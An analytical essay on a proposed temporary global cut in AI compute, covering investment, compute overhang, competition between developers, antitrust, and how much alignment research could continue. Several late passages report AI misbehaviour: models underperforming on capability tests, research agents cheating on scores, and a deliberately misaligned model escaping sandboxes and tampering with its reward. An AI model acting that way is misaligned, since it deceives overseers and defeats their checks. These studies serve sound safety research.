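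*The AI investment race* estimates that competition for market share has pushed AI investment to around 1.5 times the efficient level. If so, the industry could invest about a third less without making the economy worse off, though the estimate depends on a model of how companies compete.

Recent events suggest that investors do not worry much about slowdowns. Anthropic's shares rose by more than a third on their first day of trading, even though Amodei had promised that day to take "as long as is necessary" to make sure its systems are safe. But investors may not have believed that he would sacrifice much revenue, and they would take a working switch that governments controlled more seriously.

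The effect would also grow as the switch became more likely to be used. If warning signs raised the annual chance from 5 to 30 percent, the expected loss would rise from 7 to about 40 percent of the income from chips, and lenders would lend less before any government acted. This might slow the building of data centres at about the right time. The higher chance would also give developers a reason to rush their largest training runs before the chips were switched off, an incentive that Buterin's claim leaves out.

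## How fast would progress return when the compute does?

Progress would pick up within months of the chips coming back, and for a while it would probably be faster than before the cut. The lasting delay depends heavily on how many chips the industry built during the cut. By rough arithmetic, AI would be almost eleven months behind at the end of a one-year cut. If chipmakers had kept up their old pace and every chip came online at once, the delay would shrink to about five months over the following year. If nobody had added any chips, it would still be about ten months.

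### What builds up during a cut

A compute overhang is unused compute that builds up during a restriction and allows unusually fast progress when the restriction ends. Opponents of pausing AI often argue that chipmakers would keep making chips and researchers would keep having ideas during a pause, even though developers couldn't use the chips. When the pause ended, they argue, developers would have far more of both than they would otherwise have had at that level of capability, and AI would advance suddenly. The pause would then have caused little delay and made progress less gradual.

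The usual reply is that chips, funding and ideas all depend on the demand that the pause removes. A reader commenting on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, suggested that AI might still be an exception because it may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier AI. Most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, so no hardware builds up during a pause.

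Much of this dispute arises because people have different restrictions in mind. A ban on only the largest training runs would let sales and experiments continue, so the overhang would be nearly as large as the ban's critics fear. Chip stocks fell on 14 September 2026 after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Nvidia by 3 percent and Intel by 6 percent. But the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) also quotes Joel Brookhart, a SemiAnalysis analyst, who expected no "material slowdown" because existing models could go on serving customers. Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run also leaves most activity in place. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei says that the company's smaller research projects continue and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

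The overhang would consist of the chips made during the cut, plus any algorithms that researchers found but had too little compute to use. A 90 percent cut would stop most inference and experiments as well, so fewer new chips and ideas would accumulate. Nine tenths of the old chips would be idle, but switching them back on would only restore the compute developers had before.

### How much of the delay would last

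We can extend the earlier calculation beyond the end of a temporary cut, again assuming that software improves at a quarter of its old pace during the cut. Afterwards, training compute returns to its normal growth of fivefold a year and software efficiency to tenfold. The table shows how many months late AI would be. These are rough calculations from assumed rates, not a published forecast.

| Time since the cut ended | One-year cut, chipmakers kept pace | One-year cut, no chips added | Two-year cut, chipmakers kept pace | Two-year cut, no chips added |
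|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 10.7 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| 1 month | 8.1 | 10.6 | 14.3 | 21.0 |
| 3 months | 6.4 | 10.4 | 12.0 | 20.7 |
| 6 months | 5.7 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 20.6 |
| 12 months | 5.3 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 20.5 |

If chipmakers kept pace, developers get all their missing hardware growth back on one day. They can't switch on missing software in the same way. After a year at a quarter of the normal pace, their software is nine months behind. At these rates, software accounts for 59 percent of normal progress (log 10 ÷ log 50) and hardware for the other 41 percent, so

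lasting delay = 0.59 × months software is behind + 0.41 × months hardware is behind

Missing nine months of software progress therefore sets frontier AI back by about five months. The delay quickly shrinks towards five months because effective compute normally grows fiftyfold a year, so developers' training after the cut soon far exceeds all their earlier training.

If the cut had a credible end date, chip output would probably end up six to twelve months behind, and the formula then gives a lasting delay of about eight to ten months. In the pessimistic case, where output halved and hardware ended up 21 months behind, the lasting delay from a one-year cut would be about 14 months. The assumed growth rate of hardware matters less. If hardware normally grew only 2.5-fold a year, as the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter does, the lasting delay would be about six and a half months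 with all the chips and ten months without them.

The pace of software progress during the cut affects the lasting delay much more than the delay on the cut's last day. If chipmakers kept pace, a one-year cut would cause a lasting delay of seven months if software had stopped improving, three and a half months if it had improved at half speed, and none if it had improved at full speed. So someone who thinks algorithmic research barely needs chips should expect a one-year cut to cause a large delay that disappears soon after the compute returns.

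Software would probably catch up somewhat too, which the table ignores. Researchers could still find the ideas they missed during the cut and test at full scale what they had tried only on small models. In the equation from the LessWrong post on takeoff with 10× less compute, software that is behind improves faster because the next ideas are easier to find. With b at 0.8, software that had fallen 5.6-fold behind would at first improve about four times as fast as normal, if research effort returned at once to where it would have been without the cut. If all the chips were also available as soon as the cut ended, AI would be only about one month late a year later, instead of five.

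That is close to a worst case for anyone who wants the delay to last. It assumes that researchers can make good use of 50 times as much compute as they had the day before, and that AI agents are as useful as they would have been without the cut. Some experiments also take weeks no matter how many chips a company has. If no chips had been added, research effort would also stay below its old path, software would catch up less, and the delay would settle at about eight and a half months instead of ten.

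Real progress would also be less smooth than these figures. The statistician William Fithian told the magazine Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Engineers who had not run a cluster that large for a year or two would need some time to readjust. The public might see nothing new for months after the cut ended, and then a single model far better than the last.

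### China's ban on bitcoin mining

The closest precedent for a large loss and recovery of computing capacity is probably China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining. Bitcoin miners earn new coins by racing to solve numerical puzzles on specialised computers, and China housed close to half of the world's mining capacity when the authorities began closing mines that May. The bitcoin network's total computing power fell by about half between mid-May and early July, then returned to its old level by December.

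Miners managed this even though many had to ship their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere and find buildings and electricity for them. Some resumed in secret inside China, and miners abroad kept installing new machines. The shortage also helped: the network pays out a fixed number of coins, so each machine still running earned more. AI chips that had stayed in their racks through a cut, with customers waiting, should be back in use even faster.

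But the ban is evidence only about hardware. Mining requires no new ideas, so the miners faced nothing like the software gap that would hold AI back after a cut. They could also move to other countries, whereas a global cut would end only when governments ended it.

### Why a fast return could be more dangerous

If chips had piled up during the cut, progress would be faster than normal once it ended. After a one-year cut, developers would make more than three and a half months' worth of normal progress in the first month and over seven months' worth in the first three months. After a two-year cut, they would make eight months' worth in the first month and a year's worth in the first three. People who test new models for dangerous abilities would have correspondingly less time to examine each advance.

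Faster progress after the cut isn't obviously more dangerous in itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), an economic model of how to pace a frontier developer, separates the danger of operating a model from the danger of training a stronger one. The first grows with every month of use, while the second depends on how far capability rises, not how fast. A faster climb reduces the time spent operating each dangerous model along the way. But safety knowledge takes time to build, so a developer that climbs faster knows less about safety when it reaches each level. If safety researchers had learned a lot during the cut, a fast return might still be safer than never having made the cut.

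The worry is stronger if AI has begun to automate its own development, because extra chips would then speed up research that makes AI better at research. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this argument against *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China slow software progress from about 2030 but let compute keep growing. The world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033, and 100 times more again by 2040. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the plan, estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, if the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would take less than a day.

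Unused algorithms, as well as chips, could fuel rapid progress. Under Plan A, companies must publish new algorithms, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could use all the banned algorithms at once.

The same rule gives smaller numbers for Buterin's cut. If hardware kept growing fivefold a year, an intelligence explosion would run about three times as fast on the chips available after a one-year cut as on those available when the cut began, and nine or ten times as fast after a two-year cut. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about four months after the one-year cut and five to six weeks after the two-year cut. If hardware grew 2.5-fold a year, the explosion would be roughly twice as fast after one year and three and a half times as fast after two.

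How much this should count against a cut depends on how bad things would be without one. As Forethought points out, someone who thinks an ordinary intelligence explosion is 99 percent likely to kill everyone has little more to lose from one that is 100 times faster. But someone who expects compute shortages to prevent any explosion, and puts the risk at 10 percent, should worry that the stockpile would end the shortage.

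A growing stockpile could also end the restriction early. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause while their compute keeps doubling every six months. The follower starts six months behind and would at first need twelve months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader. After two years, it would need less than six. As that time shrinks, the leader has less time to respond, so both countries must spend more on monitoring, until the agreement is no longer worth keeping. In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months, before Buterin's longest cut would end. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes it unworkable from the start.

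These dates depend on assumed payoffs and two invented countries, so the direction is more informative than the numbers. A cut might be harder to maintain than Gan's pause, because a country could cheat by switching on chips it already has. If the cut collapsed, everyone would rush to switch their chips on at once, with no plan for bringing them back into use.

### Returning compute in stages

Governments could avoid the jump by limiting how many chips developers may use after the cut. They could let each developer use only the number of chips it had before the cut, then raise the limit fivefold a year. Progress would then return at about its old speed, and the delay would follow the "no chips added" columns of the table, even if chipmakers had kept pace during the cut. In that case, developers would start with a fifth of the existing chips after a one-year cut and a twenty-fifth after a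 two-year cut.

In Gan's model, compute quadruples every year, so a developer that starts a year late can follow its old path exactly with an eighth of its compute instead of half. Gan calls this a replay. The developer could use the rest of its compute for customers or safety research. In the version with the smallest loss, the developer first does only safety research for seven and a half months, and customers lose about 4 percent of the value of five years of service. That figure depends on how well safety research works, which nobody has measured.

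A replay leaves the overhang in place but unused. Chips that serve customers can usually train models too, so a government would have to restrict what developers do with their chips for as long as the surplus lasted. It could instead let them use up the surplus slowly. If it spread the surplus from a one-year cut over the following year, progress would be about 40 percent faster than normal for that year, instead of almost six times as fast on the first day. The lasting delay would still shrink to about five months, but progress would not jump suddenly. Spreading the surplus from a two-year cut over one year would make progress about 80 percent faster than normal.

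A timetable may not work well if new models turn out better than expected. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government measure the capabilities of frontier models, including unreleased ones, and adjust companies' research compute limits accordingly. A company that wanted its limit raised could make its models underperform on the tests. The project thinks auditors could probably catch this, for example by fine-tuning a model on AI research tasks to see whether its scores jump.

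### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A relies on a harsher remedy, in which each side can destroy the other's chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the two countries jointly controlling the supply of new chips and putting them all in data centres that both can audit. The United States would build nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China. China's data centres would be in Canada, under the same conditions. If either country broke the deal, the other would stop sending messages and destroy the violator's data centres. Forethought calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

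If an intelligence explosion takes less than a day, a country that needs several days to detect a violation or reach the data centres would be too late to stop it. The cheating country might also copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before losing its chips.

Buterin's weekly signatures resemble the "continue" messages, but no country could use them to disable only its rival, and they would take up to a week to stop anything. That is much too slow for the Plan A scenario in 2040 but might be fast enough for the five to six weeks estimated above. Governments that left the switch in place after a cut could use it again if the return went badly.

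Forethought's largest doubt is whether a country would carry out its threat to destroy a violator's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it attacks. Here, the same fear would stop a country from punishing a violation, because it would lose its own data centres in return. Forethought calculates that China would also fall from half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much, because reserve compute would survive and the United States has more of it. To keep the violator from rebuilding, the other country would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. As a possible fix, Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval.

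Forethought would rather avoid the chip stockpile by restricting hardware and letting software improve slowly. Governments that start this way can add chips later, but those that let chips pile up would struggle to get rid of them. The drawback is that better algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Forethought also thinks that running very large models whose written reasoning people can read is probably a safer way to make AI more capable than using more efficient models that reason in a form people can't follow.

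One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A also preferred to restrict the supply of compute while algorithms kept improving, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years on its own in many scenarios. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limiting research on algorithms as well as training, because developers can keep improving models without using more compute.

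The simplest way to prevent an overhang after a one- to two-year cut would be to stop making AI chips until the cut ended. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues for halting chip production, though not as part of a temporary cut. With no new chips, the lasting delay from a one-year cut would be about ten months instead of five. But chip factories would lose all their AI orders, so the financial damage would be much worse.

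### Chips that cannot train

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", in which chip factories would keep working but stop making chips that can train frontier models. They would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but lack the operations that training needs. Some of these chips could run only approved models, or have a single model built permanently into their circuits. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones arrived, so that nobody could use the old ones to restart the race. In Mint, Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and Wesley Holliday write that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

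Limiting new chips to ones designed for a single model would deal with the main cause of overhang, since the chips that accumulated would be of little use for training. It would also preserve much of the income that a 90 percent cut would eliminate. Companies already make such chips, but few buyers want them because new models replace old ones so quickly. A pause would make them a better investment.

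The chips would take time to develop, though. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inference-only chips as moderately feasible within one to four years. It warns that people could probably repurpose some of today's inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training without much effort, so chipmakers would have to make future designs deliberately bad at training. Buterin's cut might end before the first new chips arrived. A cut could still hold developers back while companies designed and built them, but Fithian says the world would need some way to govern the old chips during that time.

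Inference-only chips might still leave a partial overhang. A company with a very large stock of them could spend the pause generating synthetic data and attempts at reinforcement learning problems, then train on both when it got training chips again. Restricting the chips to approved models would limit this only if someone also checked what the models were producing.

Training chips would return slowly. Developers would have given up their old ones, and factories would have to switch production back, so even a government that wanted to end the pause at once would need perhaps a year or two to rebuild frontier training capacity. Fithian and Holliday tell Nautilus that the full ten years would require both the United States and China to want the pause and to be able to verify that the other was keeping to it. A government that wanted a pause of only one or two years could not use this method,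 because designing the chips might take that long and rebuilding training capacity afterward would take about as long.

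## Would the leading developers keep their lead?

If every developer lost the same share of its compute, the leaders would probably stay ahead, and followers would take much longer to match their best models. Followers would gain ground mainly by copying what the leaders had already released or by escaping the cut. If only the United States cut its compute, it would probably still be slightly ahead of China after one year but could fall behind during a second.

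### If everyone slows down equally

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader, both learn only from their own research, and a one-year cut slows both to one-sixth of their normal speed. Each makes two months' worth of normal progress during the cut, so the follower is still six months' worth of normal progress behind when it ends.

The gap grows a lot in calendar time. Without the cut, the follower would match the leader's current best model in six months. With a one-year cut, it would make two months' worth of that progress during the cut and the other four months' worth after the chips come back, so it would need 16 months. With a two-year cut, it would need 26 months. Models that the leader finishes after the cut would again have the usual six-month head start.

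80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* advises readers to expect whatever worries them about the best American AI to arrive from China about six months later. A uniform one-year cut would give defenders ten more months to prepare and the leader ten more months to sell the best model without a close rival.

### What followers could still copy

In practice, followers learn a lot from the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it had no American work to follow. Besides distilling American models, Chinese companies can read about promising techniques, steal secrets, or buy the same practice environments and specialised datasets that American companies use, a few months later and at lower prices.

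A cut would make some kinds of copying harder. Epoch AI points out that a follower that instantly understood a new method would still have to spend perhaps three months training a model with it, while the leader moved ahead. With a tenth of the computing power, that run would take thirty months. Even at a sixth of its normal speed, the leader would make five months' worth of progress in that time.

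Fine-tuning an existing model would become a better way to catch up. A job that used 1 percent of a follower's chips before the cut could finish in the same time on 10 percent of what remained, while the leader moved only a sixth as far as it would have without the cut. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a study in which a small DeepSeek model learned from 800,000 examples produced by the company's strongest model. The small model's score on a maths test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

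Smaller models learn less from a stronger model's outputs, though. Epoch AI reports that after several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1, the one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on a competition maths exam, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Followers with only enough computing power to run small models would gain less from copying.

Leaders can also make copying harder. According to Hindustan Times, five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from Anthropic's models in five months. Anthropic's new defences have reduced the data that such campaigns collect by 90 to 99 percent, but may cost the company 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. A leader that stopped serving customers during a cut would leave followers even less to copy.

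If a leading developer kept selling access to its models, coding would be the hardest skill to protect from copying. Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but ChinaTalk notes that customers still see the files it edits and the tests it runs, often on their own machines. Coding is also the skill most useful for automating AI research.

Theft would become more valuable. A stolen model is normally out of date within months, but under a sixfold slowdown it would be only two months of normal progress behind the leader after a year. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined government.

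Followers would probably also find it a little easier to hire. Leaders attract researchers with plentiful chips and high pay. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. A cut would shrink experiments everywhere and probably reduce the value of the leaders' shares. Some researchers would leave and take what they know to other companies, which could use it fully once the cut ended.

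Copying alone cannot put a follower ahead. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* relays a Chinese press account that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models partly for this reason. During a uniform cut, followers would therefore probably get closer to the leaders, especially in coding and other skills they can learn from examples, but not overtake them.

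### When the cut is not equal

A leader with plenty of cash could stop serving customers and use the freed computing power for research, which would let it progress at about a quarter of its normal speed. A follower that needed the income from customers would progress at about a tenth of its normal speed, so the gap would widen.

Exempting a follower from the cut would help it catch up. Based on the AI Futures Project's estimate for China, a follower that kept all its chips would progress at about half its normal speed if it had little new to copy from the leaders. The table assumes that the follower starts six months behind and that the cut lasts a year.

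| What happens | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap at the end, in normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both progress six times slower | 2 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| The leader drops its customers and the follower cannot | 3 months | 1.2 months | 7.8 months |
| The follower keeps all its chips | 2 months | 6 months | 2 months |

The last row would rarely apply to companies small enough to be exempt under Buterin's threshold, which covers only industrial-scale hardware, because they would start much further behind. If a small company had 1,000 chips and the leader had 300,000, a 90 percent cut would leave the leader with 30,000 and reduce its advantage from 300-fold to 30-fold. By the Institute for Progress's figure for the head start that a compute advantage gives without distillation, the leader's head start would eventually shrink from about 27 months to 16.

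That changes if the cut shuts large data centres down completely. The small company might then have more working chips than OpenAI. OpenAI would still have the better model but little hardware to run it on, while anyone with a few machines could keep using and fine-tuning open-weight models.

The minimum amount of compute that some experiments need mostly favours the leaders. For example, if a full-size test of a new training method needs 5 units of compute, a leader with 100 units and a follower with 10 can both run it before the cut. After a 90 percent cut, the leader has 10 units and the follower 1, so only the leader can run it. After a 99 percent cut, neither can, and the leader loses this advantage.

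### Would a cut entrench the largest companies?

Smaller companies objected strongly to the slowdown that Amodei and other executives called for in September 2026. David Bellamy, whose institute's model is about six months behind the best, told NPR that after an industry-wide freeze "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". Alvaro Bedoya, a former commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, argued in the same WKAR article that rivals who can no longer compete on quality must sell themselves to the incumbent or close. The 16 months in the first example support both arguments, because a follower that would have had a competitive product by summer would have to wait until the following year and might run out of money first.

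Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few laboratories with the most compute, capital and distribution. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that newcomers would struggle to afford compliance with rules that large companies can easily meet. According to TRT Haber's *ABD'li şirketlerin yapay zekayı "yavaşlatma" çağrılarının perde arkası sorgulanıyor*, the US Congressional Research Service has reported that some commentators suspect leading companies want a joint slowdown because it would cut their capital spending, raise their profits and support their valuations.

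These objections fit a freeze on new models much better than Buterin's cut. Under a freeze, the leader keeps all its chips and can sell its best model to everyone. After a 90 percent cut, it has a tenth of its chips, loses much of its income and can't serve most of the customers it wants. Many of those customers would switch to cheaper models that need fewer chips, as they were already doing before any cut. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* cites a September survey of 200 companies in which open-weight models made up more than a third of business AI use, up from 23 percent a year earlier.

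The companies that own chips might gain more market power than the companies with the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google could decide which customers got the remaining chips. Google also builds frontier models, so it would have the strongest position unless the rules limited how much of its own compute it could use. Smaller developers would have less cash and no control over who got chips, so Bedoya's prediction that they would sell or close seems right for many of them, even if the cut also hurt the leaders badly.

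### The antitrust lawsuit

On 18 September, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly on 12 September, when the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly backed Amodei's first essay. They argue that this makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

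Amodei had acknowledged the legal risk and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, opposed the waiver because it would let "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules.

The suit is still at an early stage. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that a judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. The ruling did not decide whether the companies broke the law.

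A government-ordered cut would hurt subscribers far more than anything the suit describes, since many would lose the service altogether. But the plaintiffs object to private coordination. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal To Slow AI* (2026), they accept companies slowing down individually or asking Congress or the White House for regulation or antitrust exemptions. The suit is therefore a problem for voluntary pacts but gives little reason to reject Buterin's proposal, in which international bodies would control the switch.

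### If only the United States cuts

Nobody could use Buterin's switch against a single country, but a government could order a cut at home, or a country could refuse to fit the chips. Amodei warns in his first essay, quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has said that "every month counts" because the United States is only six to nine months ahead.

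The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to close its gap of four to eight months if US developers stopped completely. Under a 90 percent cut, US developers would continue at about a sixth of their normal speed and would still be about two months ahead after a year, whether their lead started at four months or eight. China would catch up after 16 to 24 months, so a two-year cut could erase the lead.

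The compute figures lead to a similar conclusion. A 90 percent cut would reduce the American advantage over China from 16-fold to 1.6-fold, which by the Institute for Progress's reasoning would amount to a lead of only one or two months. If Chinese compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would overtake the reduced American total after about six months. A 99 percent cut would immediately leave China with about six times as much compute as the United States.

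The leading American company would be more likely to lose its lead if China pooled its chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America wins*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, imagined China giving a single national project 10 percent of the world's compute, while the leading American company had 15 to 20 percent. A 90 percent cut would leave that company with 1.5 to 2 percent. The scenario deliberately assumed weak enforcement of US chip sanctions and far more concentration in China than in the United States, so it is better read as a bad case than as a forecast.

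ChinaTalk is more optimistic, concluding that restricting US companies' compute, or their use of AI for research, would eliminate a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times more compute, so losing a large share of compute sets a company back less than people expect. But ChinaTalk was looking for politically realistic measures, and a 90 percent cut is much harsher.

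Qian argues that China's other strengths would not make up for a lack of chips. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't use the extra power for AI research without advanced processors and memory. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chips are also getting harder for Chinese companies to rent. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* relays a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed model releases because it lost access to some chips. Qian also thinks that fear of China persists whatever the measurements show, so no lead will ever feel large enough to slow down.

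The AI Futures Project favours restricting US developers even if China does nothing. China might follow because it also wants AI to be safe. Even if it did not, American officials would learn how to run such rules, which would help with a later international agreement, and the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. Slower US progress would also leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and steal. American security is poor, so if the United States raced to superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterwards. Using a slowdown to improve security could give the United States a larger lead at the level of capability that matters most.

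These arguments support a restriction that a government can adjust from month to month, but they are weaker for a 90 percent cut in one country, which would use up most of the lead within a year and leave little room for mistakes. The project itself thinks that a country slowing down alone can gain about a year of extra time at most, while an international agreement could provide years or even decades.

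### The race after the cut

After a uniform global cut, developers would restart in roughly the same order, so the leader would have less reason to rush than after a cut in its own country alone. But if chips had piled up during the cut, developers would make more than seven months' worth of normal progress in the first three months, and a follower six months behind could reach the leader's starting point in under three months. The leader would then have half as long as usual to test its next model before a rival had something similar. Returning the chips in stages would prevent this.

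If only the United States made the cut, the race would be tighter by the time the cut ended. American companies would get their chips back with a lead of perhaps two months, too small for benchmarks to measure reliably, and would face strong pressure to skip safety work that might lose them that lead. They would probably widen it again, since they would have far more compute than their Chinese rivals. But a government that expected the race to tighten might end the cut early, as soon as Chinese models seemed to be getting close.

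Fear of cheating would also affect a global cut. Amodei argues that any global agreement must either be verifiable beyond doubt or be mild enough that a country could survive its rival breaking it. A 90 percent cut is not mild, so by that standard it would have to be verifiable. If China secretly kept all its chips running while the United States complied, Chinese laboratories would have a little over 60 percent as much compute as American ones. If the United States cheated instead, its laboratories would have 160 times as much as China's. China would therefore have more to fear from cheating than the United States would, although American politicians mostly worry about Chinese cheating.

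## How much alignment research could be done in the time?

The main reason to want a delay is to give people time to make AI safer. Much of that work is alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what their developers and users intend. In a year with a tenth of the compute, safety researchers could probably do at least half as much as they do now, while developers made only about two months' worth of normal progress.

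If a one-year cut slowed AI progress sixfold, safety researchers would have twelve months to prepare for the AI that developers would otherwise have in two. If the shortage of chips halved the speed of safety research, they would do six normal months of work in that time, a gain of four. If safety research didn't slow at all, the gain would be ten months. If it also slowed sixfold, they would do only two months of work and gain nothing.

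### Work that needs few chips

Theoretical work, such as working out what evidence would show that a model is safe, needs almost no compute and would continue at full speed. Much of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would also continue at full speed if researchers worked on small open-weight models. Interpretability methods that train large additional networks on a frontier model's internal activity would slow down.

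AI agents can now do some alignment research with little computing power. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards). Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one H200 (an Nvidia chip), got back a score on three to five benchmarks, and tried again. The agents could not train the small model on a stronger model's answers, and a check rejected any method that made it significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

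The agents reduced all ten failures. The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic's summary. For every failure, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents, because the humans had one attempt each and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores.

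The 1,601 methods that the team analysed took about 800 chip-hours of training in total, which 1,000 chips could do in under an hour. Testing the trained models took additional compute, but both amounts are negligible for a frontier developer. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour at the prices customers pay, compared with $150 for a human researcher. If a cut made inference ten times as expensive, an agent would cost $40 an hour, still about a quarter of the human's pay. Even a 99 percent cut in compute would therefore not stop this type of research.

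Other recent studies support the same conclusion. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), AI agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise the training of a stronger one. Jengar (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, reports that in five days, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 percent of the performance that weak supervision loses, while human researchers recovered 23 percent in seven days. The agents' 800 hours of work cost $18,000, or about $22 an hour.

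A computer can score all of these tasks. The agents cheated in 2.4 percent of the August attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning, which developers now use to produce much of a model's ability.

### Work that needs the full model

Some failures appear only in the most capable models, or only when a model works for days on its own. Chen and colleagues expect research on these failures to go more slowly, because researchers need many long runs to observe them.

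If a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 day-long tasks, researchers would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. At $4 an hour, those runs would cost about $290,000. Testing 50 possible fixes as thoroughly would cost more than $14 million, or more than $140 million if inference became ten times as expensive. For a failure that happens once in a million tasks, the run counts and costs would be a thousand times larger. Evaluations like these would slow down a lot on a tenth of the compute.

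Fixing a frontier model takes less. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, before it had gone through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. If compute were the only limit and the project got a tenth as much, it would take 25 days, so a company could repeat it 14 times in a year. However, the scores cover only the ten failures and come from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to score well on.

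The cut would limit large training experiments most. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes deliberately training an Opus-class model on 80 flawed practice environments from the company's own reinforcement learning, where models had cheated or could have. The model tried to break out of simulated sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. Experiments like this can show where misbehaviour comes from, which is hard to learn by studying a finished model, but they need enough compute to train a large model.

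Monitoring also takes compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that checking the company's models' reasoning and actions for dangerous behaviour adds about 20 percent to the compute used for the monitored inference. If a developer had 10 units of compute left and monitored everything, about 1.7 units would be used for monitoring.

Researchers have estimated how strongly algorithmic progress depends on compute, but nobody seems to have done so for safety research as a whole. The AI Futures Project notes only that some research agendas need a lot of compute, for experiments or for monitoring. Chen and colleagues think human researchers' time is what limits progress on well-understood failures. Even if safety research depended on compute as strongly as algorithmic research does on the lowest plausible estimate (an elasticity of 0.3),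 a tenfold cut would only halve its speed. Work on frontier models would slow more, and theory and small experiments would slow less.

### Exempting safety research from the cut

Buterin's all-or-nothing switch could not exempt safety research. Under a different kind of cut, a government could let developers run extra chips for safety work, but developers might use them to make their models more capable.

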